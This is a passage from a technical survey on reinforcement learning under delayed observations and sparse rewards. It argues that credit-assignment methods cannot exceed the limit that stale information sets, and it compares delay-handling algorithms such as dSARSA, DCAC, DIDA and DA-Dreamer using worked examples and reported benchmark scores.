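A network with perfect memory still knows only what has reached it, and so does an agent that assigns credit perfectly. Better feedback about past actions doesn't tell the agent where it is now. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Sparse-reward methods change the signal that an agent learns from, but not the information that its policy receives when it acts.
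2. Stale information limits which policies the agent can carry out, because a policy can respond only to what has arrived.
3. A better learning signal helps the agent find a good policy among those it can carry out, but it doesn't add any policies to that set.

If all three hold, no sparse-reward method can lift an agent above the best policy that its information allows. Let $I_t$ be everything the agent knows at step $t$, let $\Pi_I$ be the set of policies that choose actions from $I_t$ alone, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$. Whatever signal produced the learned policy $\hat\pi$,

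$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_I} J(\pi)$$

The methods described earlier fit the first premise. Reward redistribution, eligibility traces and shaping change the numbers in the learning update, while goal relabelling and exploration bonuses mostly change the episodes that the agent learns from. For example, *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) turns a single reward at the end of an episode into a reward for every step. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, receives the present state both before and after this change to the rewards.

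When only the learning data is delayed, a policy can still read the current state, which it can't do when its observations are delayed. For this reason, as Chen and colleagues point out, the algorithms and proofs for delayed learning data don't carry over to delayed observations.

### Perfect credit with an old state

Suppose the agent in the two-sided world sees the side five steps late, and the learner has a perfect critic. When a side arrives, the critic gives the exact reward that each of the two answers would have earned at that step, which is the best any credit method could do.

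Out of 1,000 steps at which the last seen side was left, the correct answer is "left" in about 664 and "right" in the other 336. The critic labels every case correctly, but the agent can't tell the two groups apart when it has to answer. Because of the Markov property, sides from before the last seen one don't help. Always answering "left" is correct about 664 times and any other rule does worse, so the ceiling on accuracy stays at 0.66.

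An agent that sees the present side but gets only a total reward at the end of each 20-step episode can earn at most 1 point per step, though it may take a long time to reach that rate. Suppose it answers at random for 600 episodes, enough to compare the average totals for both answers on both sides, and then names the side it sees. It earns an average of 10 points per episode at first and 20 afterwards. The agent with the perfect critic earns about 13.3 points every 20 steps. It leads by nearly 2,000 points after 600 episodes, but the agent with delayed rewards overtakes it after about 900.

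A better credit-assignment method would let the agent with delayed rewards learn in fewer than 600 episodes, but it would not help the agent with delayed observations, which already plays as well as it can with stale information.

### Adding the agent's own actions

One objection is that credit assignment methods can handle stale information because the augmented state turns a delayed problem back into an ordinary MDP. Standard algorithms then apply without changes for the delay, as Lee, Kim and Han (2026) note in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, and so do credit assignment methods.

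However, the improvement comes from the new input. The original two-sided world can't show this, because the agent's answers never change the side. In a steering version, the agent chooses at each step to stay or switch sides. Its choice succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise it ends up on the side it didn't choose. It earns 1 if it ends the step on the left. The agent observes each side one step late, together with the reward that depends on it.

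| What the policy receives | Best average reward |
|---|---|
| The present side | 0.90 |
| The side one step ago and the action since | 0.82 |
| Only the side one step ago, with random choices allowed | 0.68 |
| Only the side one step ago, with a fixed rule | 0.50 |

The fixed rule of switching after seeing right and staying after seeing left fails because the agent may already have switched. If it is on the right and switches, the next observation still shows the right, so it switches back. Under this rule the agent is on the left half the time, and the other three fixed rules do no better. Randomizing the choice helps a little. An agent that always stays after seeing left and switches 43% of the time after seeing right reaches 0.68.

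Perfect credit assignment changes none of these numbers. A learner that has it but ignores its last action can't exceed 0.68, while an ordinary learner that includes that action in its state can reach 0.82 with enough training. The augmented state doesn't recover the remaining 0.08 because it only uses information the agent already had.

Credit-assignment methods can still speed up learning on the augmented states, which may be very numerous. The choice of input can also affect learning speed. Liotet describes real-time reinforcement learning experiments in which returns rose when the agent received information beyond the augmented state, although that information was redundant in theory.

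### Memory that the agent learns from reward

A designer doesn't have to build the augmented state by hand. A recurrent policy trained end to end on reward alone could learn to remember its recent actions and work out the present state from them. In the steering game, a recurrent network that receives the late side and its own last action can learn the 0.82 policy. If the network explores at random, it needs the action as an input because it can't otherwise know which action it took.

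This is a good objection to the claim that delayed observation needs a special algorithm, but not to the limit itself, because the past observations and actions in the network's memory are already part of $I_t$.

Credit assignment does affect whether the network learns the right memory. Ni and colleagues observe that future rewards determine what an agent should learn to remember. If those rewards come long after the event it needs to remember, the network gets little guidance about what to store. For example, the Transformers in the T-Mazes handled far longer corridors when mistakes were penalized immediately. A better learning signal can therefore help a recurrent policy get closer to its limit.

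### A reward that reveals the state

The argument depends on the reward giving no information about the present state. In the two-sided world, an immediate reward does give such information, because the agent can infer the side from the score of its answer. If the agent observes the side five steps late but receives each score immediately, it knows the previous step's side before it answers again, and its accuracy rises from 0.66 to 0.90.

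The agent doesn't need the late observations. If it repeats its last answer after a reward of 1 and changes it after a reward of 0, it is right with probability 0.90.

Here the reward serves as an observation, so it adds to the agent's information and raises the limit. But the policy can only use this information if it receives the reward and its own last answer as inputs. An ordinary policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ that receives only the late side remains at 0.66, no matter how quickly the learner gets the rewards.

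Formal models usually delay the reward along with the state, because an immediate reward could reveal information about the current state. Lee and colleagues do so "to prevent the agent from extracting partial state information", and Chen and colleagues also give each state and its reward the same delay. This is unnecessary with an action delay because, as Liotet notes, the agent already sees the current state, so an immediate reward adds no information.

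How much a reward reveals depends on the task. A reward equal to the agent's speed reveals that speed and perhaps little else. A sparse reward usually reveals less than a frequent one. In the 20-step game, the total arrives after the last answer, too late to help with any answer in that episode.

Reward shaping can create such a leak by accident. In the two-sided world with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the shaping function $\Phi$ is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. After the answer "left", the original reward and the shaping term add up to 0.9 if the next side is left and 0 if it is right. A policy that receives this sum on time can determine the present side before every answer and always answer correctly.

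A simulator can compute this sum because it has access to the current side. A real robot with a slow sensor can't, so a policy that learned to rely on the shaped reward would fail outside the simulator. If the shaping term reaches only the learner, or arrives with the late state, it gives the policy no new information and the limit does not change.

### When actions decide what the agent sees

The second premise also may not hold when the agent can influence what information it gets. In Ryabchenko and Mou's action-triggered model, the agent has to learn which actions are worth taking for the information they provide, which can be a credit assignment problem.

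Suppose that in the two-sided world the agent sees the side only when it looks, and each look subtracts 1 point from its reward. Compared with guessing, a look gains 0.5 points on the first answer, 0.4 on the second and 0.32 on the third, so the total gain exceeds the penalty only at the third answer. An agent that judges a look by its immediate result will stop looking and earn 0.5 points per step. An agent that also credits the look with the later answers can learn the best schedule, a look every six steps, which earns 0.64 points per step after the penalty.

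A credit-assignment method can therefore teach an agent to get fresher information where it is available. The agent's expected return is then limited to that of the best policy that also chooses when to observe. If every state arrives five steps late whatever the agent does, the agent has no such choice to learn.

### States paired with the wrong actions

The objection that comes closest to refuting the argument is that a late state also corrupts credit. Suppose a learner ignores the delay and treats the newest state it has received as the present one. At step $t$ it holds the state $s_{t-d}$ and the reward that came with it, and it has just chosen $a_t$. It then computes the TD error as

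$$r_{t-d} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t-d+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_{t-d}, a_t)$$

But the reward and the move to $s_{t-d+1}$ followed from $a_{t-d}$, not $a_t$. One-step TD learning makes the same mismatch under an action delay.

In the two-sided world with a delay of five, this mistake prevents learning completely. While the agent answers at random, its current answer is unrelated to a reward from five steps ago. The agent therefore records an average reward of 0.5 for both answers on both sides and has no reason to prefer either.

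Schuitema (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots*, corrects the pairing with an algorithm called dSARSA, a version of SARSA for a known delay. The learner counts back $d$ steps and uses the action that was really in force:

$$r_{t-d} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t-d+1}, a_{t-d+1}) - Q(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})$$

*Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) describes the same correction in terms of the augmented state. dSARSA credits the last seen state and the oldest action in the list, whereas ordinary SARSA would use the newest action. The table of values stays small because the learner needs the stored actions only for its updates.

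With the right pairing, the learner in the two-sided world gets a reward of 1 for every matching answer and 0 for every other. It learns to name the last side it saw, which is the best rule available, and its accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.66. Correcting the credit removes one of the two losses caused by late observation, but the learner still has to answer from stale information.

Delays in real machines are rarely a whole number of steps, so two actions can take effect during one step. If the delay is 0.74 of a step, the previous action applies for 74% of the step and the new one for the rest. Schuitema shows that the learner can use the weighted average, $0.74\,a_{t-1} + 0.26\,a_t$, as the action for that step. This works when the steps are short, the system responds almost linearly within each one, and an average of two actions is also a valid action, as it is with motor torques.

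#### What dSARSA leaves unsolved

A policy trained with dSARSA still chooses its action from the last seen state alone. The clearest example of good values leading to poor actions is dQ, a related algorithm that applies the same correction to Q-learning, which learns the values of the best policy. Schuitema shows that dQ without eligibility traces converges to the correct values for a world without delay. In the steering game, it would learn that staying is best on the left and switching is best on the right. An agent that applies these values to the side it saw one step ago follows the obvious fixed rule and earns 0.50.

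Schuitema has no such guarantee for dSARSA, because the standard convergence proof for SARSA assumes that the agent can carry out its chosen action at once. But dSARSA learns the values of the policy as it runs under the delay, which can be an advantage. He tested dQ and dSARSA with a delay of two steps on a W-shaped maze with the goal in the middle corridor, which delayed agents tend to run past. The score was the total number of steps to the goal from all 60 starting positions. With suitable learning rates, the other methods needed 800 steps or fewer, while dQ without traces never got much below 1,000.

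dSARSA performed at least twice as well as ordinary SARSA at equal learning rates. For most of the methods, slower learning also gave much better final policies. The same last seen state can hide several present states, so a good value has to average over many experiences.

*Prediction for Control Delay on Reinforcement Learning*, by Saito, Narisawa and Shinohara, adds the missing prediction of the present state. The agent learns its values with the dSARSA correction and counts how often each action leads from one state to another. Before acting, it uses these counts to predict the present state, assuming, as Walsh and colleagues do, that the most likely outcome always happens. It then looks up the values for that state. In the steering game, this would raise the 0.50 policy to 0.82.

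In tests on a smaller W-shaped maze with a delay of five steps, the agent with prediction did as well as a SARSA agent without delay when every move succeeded, while dSARSA alone did not. When moves went in a random wrong direction 30% of the time, the agent with prediction still beat the other delayed agents but earned less than the agent without delay. This fits the earlier result that the loss from delay disappears in deterministic environments.

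The correction also has to use the right delay. When the true delay was five steps, assuming four or six made learning much slower. Saito and colleagues solved this by running one learner for each possible delay and following the one that best predicted the next state. This method found the true delay before the first episode ended in the deterministic maze, with possible delays of up to 15 steps.

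Researchers disagree about how well policies that use only the last seen state perform. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* says that dSARSA, a method of this kind, performs very well in practice, whereas *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* reports that it gets worse quickly as delays grow. In one of the second paper's tests, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target under random delays. A policy without memory succeeded in 25% of trials, and a method that modelled the delays succeeded in all of them. Both findings can hold if the state changes little during short delays and a lot during long ones.

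### Tasks with both problems

A task can have a late state and a sparse reward at once. In the 20-step version of the two-sided game, the best expected scores are:

| | Agent sees the present side | Agent sees the side five steps late |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer's score arrives with its side | 20 | 12.5 |
| One total arrives at the end | 20 | 12.5 |

The agent that sees states late has to guess on the first five questions, which earns it 2.5 points on average. It answers the other 15 with an accuracy of 0.66, for about 10 more points. The way the reward arrives affects how long the agent takes to reach its best score, but not what that score is.

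The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose the learner sees the side late and compares its average total after naming the last side it saw with its average total after naming the other side. The true difference is only 0.33 points, compared with 1 point when it sees the present side. To measure the smaller difference with the same relative precision, the learner needs about 1,500 episodes with each answer instead of 150.

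The learner can avoid this by waiting until the episode ends, when the remaining sides arrive and it can match each answer with the side that was really there. The regression described earlier then recovers the reward for each combination of side and answer from as few as four episodes. Handling the sparse reward therefore requires a credit method that works on the complete record, after the late states have arrived. Handling the late state requires a policy that uses the last seen side and the actions since, and combines the recovered rewards with its belief about the present. If 12.5 points aren't enough, the agent needs fresher observations.

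Schuitema's experiments include a task of this mixed kind, a simulated arm with two joints. The learner set new motor torques every 0.05 seconds. It earned 100 when both joints were almost still and close to their target angles, and lost 1 on every other step. Every learner used eligibility traces, which help with late rewards. Without delay, SARSA with traces learned the task smoothly. With a delay of 0.025 seconds or more, it learned slowly or repeatedly lost what it had learned, and at 0.05 seconds it hardly learned at all. The traces still passed credit back over many steps, but to the wrong actions.

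At a delay of 0.037 seconds, dSARSA with the same traces learned the task reliably, though more slowly than the agent without delay. It learned faster than SARSA on the augmented state, and their final performance was statistically indistinguishable. Schuitema concludes that predicting the state would have added little here. The delay was shorter than one step, so the arm had barely moved by the time each action took effect.

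## Learning methods built for delayed observation

Schuitema's arm had a delay shorter than one step, so a policy that saw only the last state could control it. With longer delays, the agent also has to use its own recent actions. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) sorts the methods for handling delay into three groups: those that add recent actions to the state, those that predict the present state, and those built for random delays or partly hidden states. Many newer methods combine these approaches, and several learn from information that arrives too late to act on.

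### The true state arrives in time for training

In the two-sided world with a delay of five, the agent answers at step 20 knowing only the side at step 15. The side at step 20 arrives at step 25, too late for that answer, but the learner can then use it to complete its record of step 20.

Actor-critic algorithms can use such records directly. They train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the values of actions so that the actor can improve. The critic runs only during training, so it can receive the true state, while the actor receives only the information it will have when it acts.

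In the two-sided world, a critic that takes the true side as input has to learn four values, one for each combination of side and answer. It would have to learn 128 if it took the augmented state instead, because there are 64 augmented states and two answers. The actor improves by averaging the critic's values over the records that looked the same to it when it had to answer. The critic's extra information speeds up learning, but the actor's accuracy stays at 0.66, as with the perfect critic described earlier.

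### Action buffers and replaced actions

The most direct method is to give a standard algorithm the augmented state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, soft actor-critic (SAC) with an action delay of one step scored close to random when it received only the observation, but it learned the task when it also received the last action.

For random delays, the paper uses a buffer of the last $K$ actions, where $K$ is the longest total delay, and adds the current observation delay and the current action delay. To measure the total delay, the environment labels each observation with the last action it had applied. The agent finds that action in its buffer and counts the steps since it chose that action.

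Learning from old episodes is harder when the agent's state includes a buffer of the actions chosen since the last observed state. Suppose the delay is three steps, and the agent at step 10 knows $s_7$ and has since chosen $a_7$, $a_8$ and $a_9$. It now chooses $a_{10}$. States $s_8$, $s_9$ and $s_{10}$ arrive at steps 11 to 13, but they don't depend on $a_{10}$. The first state that does is $s_{11}$, which arrives at step 14. One-step updates therefore have to carry value back through several augmented states to reach $a_{10}$. A multi-step target would be faster, but it would be biased because the stored actions after step 10 come from an older policy.

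The paper's algorithm, Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC), removes the bias by changing the record. It replaces $a_{10}$, $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$ with actions from the current policy. The states and rewards that arrive up to step 13 would have been the same with any choice of these actions, so the edited fragment is exactly what the current policy could have produced. In general, the learner can extend a fragment to its $t$-th step as long as the total delay of each observation in it satisfies

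$$\omega_t + \alpha_t \ge t$$

where $\omega_t$ is the observation delay and $\alpha_t$ the action delay. A longer delay thus allows a longer fragment.

The researchers tested DCAC on MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include making a two-legged HalfCheetah run and a one-legged Hopper hop. With a constant total delay of five steps, DCAC clearly beat SAC given the same augmented input. They also recorded the WiFi delays between a computer and a flying robot and replayed them in the simulator with steps of 20 milliseconds. Some delays reached a second, but when a message took more than 80 milliseconds, a newer one had almost always arrived first, so the agent could discard the older one. Under these delays, only DCAC made real progress on HalfCheetah, and no algorithm learned to control the four-legged Ant.

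When action delays are random, the agent may not know when its action will arrive. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) has the agent send a table of actions with one row for each possible arrival step. A learned model predicts the state at each of these steps, and the policy uses each prediction to choose the actions in that step's row.

### Predicting the present state

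A policy for an environment without delay can work under delay if it has an estimate of the present state. Model-based simulation, a shortcut from Walsh and colleagues, estimates that state by assuming that each action has its most likely outcome.

Suppose the most likely outcome fails to happen with probability 0.05, the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards are at most 1. The error bound for this shortcut is then

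$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05 \times 1}{(1-0.9)^2} = 4.5$$

on a scale where the best possible value is 10. In the steering game with this slip probability, the planner assumes that every move succeeds and expects a value of 10. An agent without delay actually gets 9.5, and one with a delay of one step gets 9.05, so the bound is very loose.

The bound also leaves out the delay. In *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, it compares an undelayed policy's value in the real world with its value in the simplified one. With a delay of 21 steps, the steering agent gets 5.49, and the planner's estimate is too high by just over 4.5.

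Neural versions of this method learn a model that predicts one step ahead and apply it repeatedly. If each prediction were right 95% of the time and any mistake made all later predictions wrong, the final prediction would be right 77% of the time after five steps and 36% after twenty.

#### Averaging over the belief

Planning for only the most likely state can lead to a poor action when the belief is spread over several states. Suppose the belief gives three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Action A earns 1 only in the first state, and action B earns 1 only in the other two. A planner that considers only the most likely state picks A and earns 0.4 on average, although B would earn 0.6.

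Agarwal and Aggarwal therefore choose the action with the highest average value over the whole belief:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s \mid x_t)\, Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $Q^*$ is the optimal action value in the problem without delay. The learner estimates it from the delayed state observations and stores one entry per state and action, so the table doesn't grow with the delay. Computing the belief takes on the order of $d\,|S|^2$ operations per decision, or about 50,000 for 100 states and a delay of five.

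They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a slippery grid, and on balancing a pole on a cart. With delays of two and four steps, it got more reward per episode than model-based simulation, dQ and a learner on augmented states, whose learning slowed clearly at a delay of four. With random delays, they compared it only with model-based simulation, and it again did better. Raising the average delay from one step to three barely reduced its performance on Frozen Lake.

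Their theorem limits how far the value can fall below the average undelayed value over the belief:

$$\sum_s b(s \mid x)\,V^*(s) - V(x) \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\Big)$$

With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 50. This gives no information, because no policy can lose more than 10 here. The bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only if $\gamma$ is below $1/|A|$, which is 0.5 for two actions. It does not depend on the delay or the belief, so it stays at 50 even when the agent sees the current state and loses nothing.

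#### Planning as if the delay were about to end

The undelayed values $Q^*$ are calculated for an agent that sees every later state on time. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. In the first, a coin toss decides which of two buttons gives 1 point and which gives 0. In the second, both buttons give 0.8. An agent without delay sees the toss and earns 1 in the first room, so $Q^*$ is higher for that room. A delayed agent has to press a button before it learns the result, so it earns 0.5 there on average. If it chooses its room by $Q^*$, it earns 0.3 points less on average than it would in the second room.

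Learning on augmented states avoids this mistake because the values come from the rewards the delayed agent receives. Model-based simulation and imitation of an undelayed expert both make the mistake.

### Copying an expert that sees the present

*Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* splits the problem into two easier ones. Its algorithm, DIDA, first trains an expert with standard methods in an environment without delay. It then trains a delayed policy to copy the expert:

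1. The expert acts, and the learner records its action at each step along with the augmented state that a delayed agent would have had.
2. The imitator learns to predict the expert's action from the augmented state.
3. The imitator acts, and the learner asks the expert what it would have done in each state the imitator reached.
4. The learner adds these answers to the data, trains the imitator again and returns to step 3.

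Steps 3 and 4 matter because the imitator makes mistakes that the expert never makes. Without these steps, the imitator would have no examples of how to recover.

The same augmented state can hide several present states, in which the expert acts differently. An imitator that reproduces how often the expert takes each action learns the policy

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_s b(s \mid x)\, \pi_E(a \mid s)$$

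where $\pi_E$ is the expert. In the two-sided world with a delay of five, this policy names the last seen side 66% of the time and the other side 34% of the time. It is right with probability $0.664^2 + 0.336^2 \approx 0.55$. An imitator that always takes the expert's most frequent action reaches 0.66. The form of the policy and the training loss therefore affect the result.

The paper bounds the imitator's loss for smooth problems, where a small change in the state or action has a small effect:

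$$\sum_s b(s \mid x)\,V^{\pi_E}(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(x) \;\le\; \frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(s,s')\big]$$

$L_\pi$ limits how much the expert's behaviour changes between nearby states, and $L_Q$ limits how much the value changes between nearby actions. The states $s$ and $s'$ are two independent draws from the belief, averaged over the augmented states that the imitator visits. In the two-sided world, if we set the distance between the two sides and between the two answers to 1, both constants are 1. Two draws differ with probability $2 \times 0.664 \times 0.336 \approx 0.446$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 4.46. The expert's value is 10 and the imitator's is 5.54, so the loss equals the bound.

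Two further bounds follow from this one. The first is proportional to the delay and to how far the state can move in one step, so it isn't zero even in a deterministic environment. The second uses the standard deviation of the belief, which is zero in that case. The paper also constructs problems in which every delayed policy's loss is at least about 40% of the second bound. A smooth expert gives a smaller bound, so the researchers trained their experts with SAC, which tends to produce smooth policies.

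The researchers tested DIDA with a delay of five steps on balancing a pendulum and on four MuJoCo tasks, with ten training runs each. Even counting the expert's training steps, DIDA learned faster than all the other delayed methods, except for SAC on the augmented state in the pendulum task. On HalfCheetah it was the best delayed method but did much worse than the expert. The researchers think this is partly because each episode began with random actions, which left the cheetah on its head when the policy took control. They left out DCAC because it took more than 50 times as long to run in early tests.

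They also tested a delay that wasn't a whole number of steps. An agent traded euros against dollars once a minute, with each order taking effect 10 seconds late. The expert learned from 2016 and 2017 exchange rates, and the imitator made a profit on 2019 rates after accounting for the gap between buying and selling prices.

### Updating a belief when readings arrive out of order

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* handles random delays in problems where each observation shows only part of the state. Its method builds on Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policy on episodes generated by that model. The world model is a neural network that keeps a compact internal state and predicts how each action changes it.

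If the observation for a step has arrived, the network updates its internal state using that observation and the previous internal state and action. If not, it predicts the internal state from the previous state and action alone. Suppose at step 15 the agent has the observations up to step 12 and the one for step 14. It starts from its internal state at step 12, predicts step 13, uses the observation for step 14 and predicts step 15. When the observation for step 13 arrives, the agent returns to step 12 and runs the sequence again with that observation.

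When a delayed observation arrives, the agent has to go back to its stored observations because a belief can lose information that matters later. Suppose the hidden state is whether the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses is even. If one result is missing, the agent's belief that the number is even is 0.5, whatever the other results were. When the missing result arrives, the agent can't work out the answer from that belief, but it can from the stored results. If delays are at most $D$ steps, the agent never needs to store more than $D$ observations.

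The learner waits until every observation of an episode has arrived, then trains the world model on the complete sequence. It uses the recorded delays to reconstruct the beliefs the agent would have had at the time, and trains the policy on those beliefs.

The researchers compared this method, DA-Dreamer, with a version of Dreamer that received whatever observations had arrived at each step. With delays drawn evenly from 0 to 10 steps, DA-Dreamer scored 4,985 on HalfCheetah, the simpler version 1,960 and DCAC 3,841. But with delays of up to 20 steps, the simpler version scored 2,982 on Hopper and DA-Dreamer 1,714.

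They also trained agents with delays of 0 to 20 steps and tested them with shorter ones. DA-Dreamer did much better with the shorter delays, while DCAC hardly improved. The researchers argue that a good method for random delays should benefit from fresher information, since otherwise one could hold back every observation until the longest delay had passed.

Four robot tasks with camera images had episodes of only 50 steps. These are the shares of successful episodes with delays of about 20 steps:

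| Task | Newest image only | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reach a target | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Slide a plate | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Even when delays were at most five steps, an agent that paused until a new image arrived reliably solved only the drawer task. When the researchers added random noise to the actions and used delays of about 10 steps, DA-Dreamer's lead in success rate on the button task nearly disappeared (0.49 versus 0.47).

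DA-Dreamer's prediction errors add up over a long delay. Recomputing the belief also takes more computation as the longest delay grows, which matters if the agent has little time to choose its action.

### Holding every state back to the longest delay

*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* deliberately takes the approach those researchers warned against. If no state arrives more than $o_{\max}$ steps late, the conservative agent uses each state exactly $o_{\max}$ steps after it occurred, even if the state arrived earlier. This makes the delay constant, so any algorithm for constant delay works without changes. The agent needs to know the order of the states and the longest delay, but not each state's delay.

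The paper combines this rule with belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL), an algorithm for constant delay. BPQL's critic estimates the value of actions in the true state once that state has arrived, while its actor receives the augmented state. For the next step, the critic uses an action the delayed actor would choose, so it estimates the delayed policy's return and avoids the mistake with the two rooms. Its estimates are approximate because the value of an augmented state can depend on more than the present state.

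On six MuJoCo tasks, the researchers rescaled scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was SAC without delay. The conservative agent averaged 0.91 when the longest delay was 5 steps and 0.81 when it was 10. The next best method scored 0.28 lower at 5 steps and 0.34 lower at 10. In most cases, the conservative agent scored close to BPQL with a constant delay equal to the longest delay.

The paper says this conversion loses no performance, but that is true only in comparison with a constant delay equal to the maximum. Suppose each side in the two-sided world arrives after 1 to 5 steps, with all delays equally likely. An agent that always uses the newest side to have arrived is right with probability 0.79, while the conservative agent is right with probability 0.66. If delays range from 1 to 20 steps, the probabilities fall to 0.68 and 0.51.

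A few very late messages make this worse. In the WiFi recordings, the longest delays were about 50 steps of 20 milliseconds, so a conservative agent would have to act on states about a second old. DCAC could ignore those messages because newer ones had already arrived.

### Merging augmented states

Lee and colleagues reduce the number of augmented states by treating two of them as the same if they imply the same belief. In the 30-state row without failures, an agent last seen at state 12 that has since moved right three times is at state 15. An agent last seen at state 16 that has since moved left twice and right once is also at state 15, so both need the same action.

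If transitions are deterministic, every belief puts all its probability on one state, so merging leaves no more augmented states than real ones. With 100 states, four actions and a delay of five steps, merging reduces 102,400 augmented states to at most 100. Lee and colleagues prove that the best policy for the merged problem is also best for the original one, and that learning needs a number of samples of the same order as without delay.

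In a random world, merging can cost reward. Liotet's example with two routes showed that augmented states with the same belief can differ in how soon the agent will learn where it is. Lee and colleagues bound this loss by

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(C_1 + \frac{\gamma\,\xi}{2(1-\gamma)}\,C_2\Big)$$

Here $C_1$ is the largest error that merging causes in the expected reward, $C_2$ is the largest total error in the transition probabilities, and $\xi$ is the range of the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\xi = 1$ and both errors at 0.01, the loss is at most 1.1, where discounted returns can span a range of 10.

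For continuous tasks, Lee and colleagues use the undelayed problem itself as the merged one. They rebuild undelayed transitions from the record after the late states have arrived and use them to train an undelayed actor and critic. They then train an actor on the augmented state to match the average and the spread of the undelayed actor's actions, while BPQL also trains it directly. These are their scores on HalfCheetah, where SAC without delay scored 8,608:

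| Method | Delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC on the last seen state | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| SAC on the augmented state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| SAC with a predicted state | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| Imitation of an undelayed policy (VDPO) | 4,820 | 3,329 | 2,342 |
| BPQL | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| Merged augmented states | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

The advantage of merging grows with the delay. On HalfCheetah it is negligible at 5 steps. On Ant, imitation scored higher than merging at delays of 5 and 10 steps, but merging scored higher at 20.

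Lee and colleagues also added random noise to the actions at a delay of 10 to make transitions less predictable. With the strongest noise, the merging method kept 65% of its noise-free score on HalfCheetah, and BPQL kept 75%. BPQL also held up better on two of the other four tasks, and merging held up better on the remaining two. The exact result for merging no longer applies under this noise, and the method assumes a fixed delay.

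### Hindsight critics

All the methods above give the policy more than the last seen state. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, asked how much a learner can gain without this extra input. Their critic receives the late observation, the action, and the true state from the completed record. The actor receives only the late observation, so the policy needs no memory or predictive model after training. The rest of the algorithm is SAC.

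They trained agents on eight tasks with constant delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, using 20 training runs for each combination. The score is the average height of a curve fitted to the returns over this range of delays. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 would match the best single episode of any algorithm at every delay:

| Task | SAC | SAC with hindsight critics | SAC with recent actions | Both |
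|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Reacher | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Swimmer | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Hindsight critics helped about as much as adding actions to the policy's input on HalfCheetah, but the actions helped much more on Pendulum and Reacher. López and Cruz nevertheless consider the two gains comparable. PPO, which ignores delay, beat both SAC and the hindsight method on four of the eight tasks.

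As the steering game showed, even a perfect critic can't make up for a policy that ignores its last action. The hindsight method also depends on a fixed delay, because the actor has to learn to anticipate the state a constant number of steps ahead.

### How the methods compare

The methods differ in what they need when the agent acts and in why they can fall short of the best return that the delay allows:

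| Method | Memory when acting | Learned model | Random delay | Main reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action buffer (DCAC) | Recent actions | None | Yes, up to the buffer's length | Slow learning with long buffers |
| Predicted state or belief | Recent actions | One-step model | Yes, with time stamps | Values assume that later states arrive on time |
| Imitation (DIDA) | Recent actions | None, but needs an undelayed expert | Not tested | Expert's choices may not suit a delayed agent |
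| World model (DA-Dreamer) | Internal state and late observations | World model | Yes, also out of order | Prediction errors add up |
| Conservative agent | Recent actions | Depends on the algorithm it uses | Yes, if the longest delay is known | Ignores fresher states |
| Merged states | Recent actions | None in the tested version | No | Exact only in deterministic worlds |
| Hindsight critics | None | None | No | Policy ignores its recent actions |

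#### Scores that disagree

The published scores don't give a reliable ranking. Two papers tested DCAC on MuJoCo with random delays of up to 10 or 20 steps:

| Task and longest delay | *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* | *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 10 | 1,825 | 3,841 |
| Hopper, 10 | 1,262 | 2,395 |
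| Humanoid, 10 | 1,024 | 1,063 |
| HalfCheetah, 20 | 861 | 2,145 |
| Hopper, 20 | 13 | 6 |

The first paper's delays start at one step and the second's at zero, and the first uses states only in the order in which they occurred. The papers also use different versions of the tasks, and they may measure performance differently. The first paper's score for SAC without delay is the same as the one in Lee and colleagues, who average returns over the whole of training. That average depends on how fast a method learns as well as on how good its final policy is.

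This may also explain why some delayed agents seem to do better than undelayed ones. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Ant, SAC without delay scored 3,279, while imitation with a delay of five scored 4,373. A longer delay can't raise the best possible return, so the undelayed SAC agent must have been far from optimal for much of training.

Delays with the same number of steps can also last very different amounts of time. A step lasts 0.05 seconds in HalfCheetah and 0.008 seconds in Hopper, so a 20-step delay lasts 1 second in HalfCheetah and 0.16 seconds in Hopper.

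#### What the benchmarks leave untested

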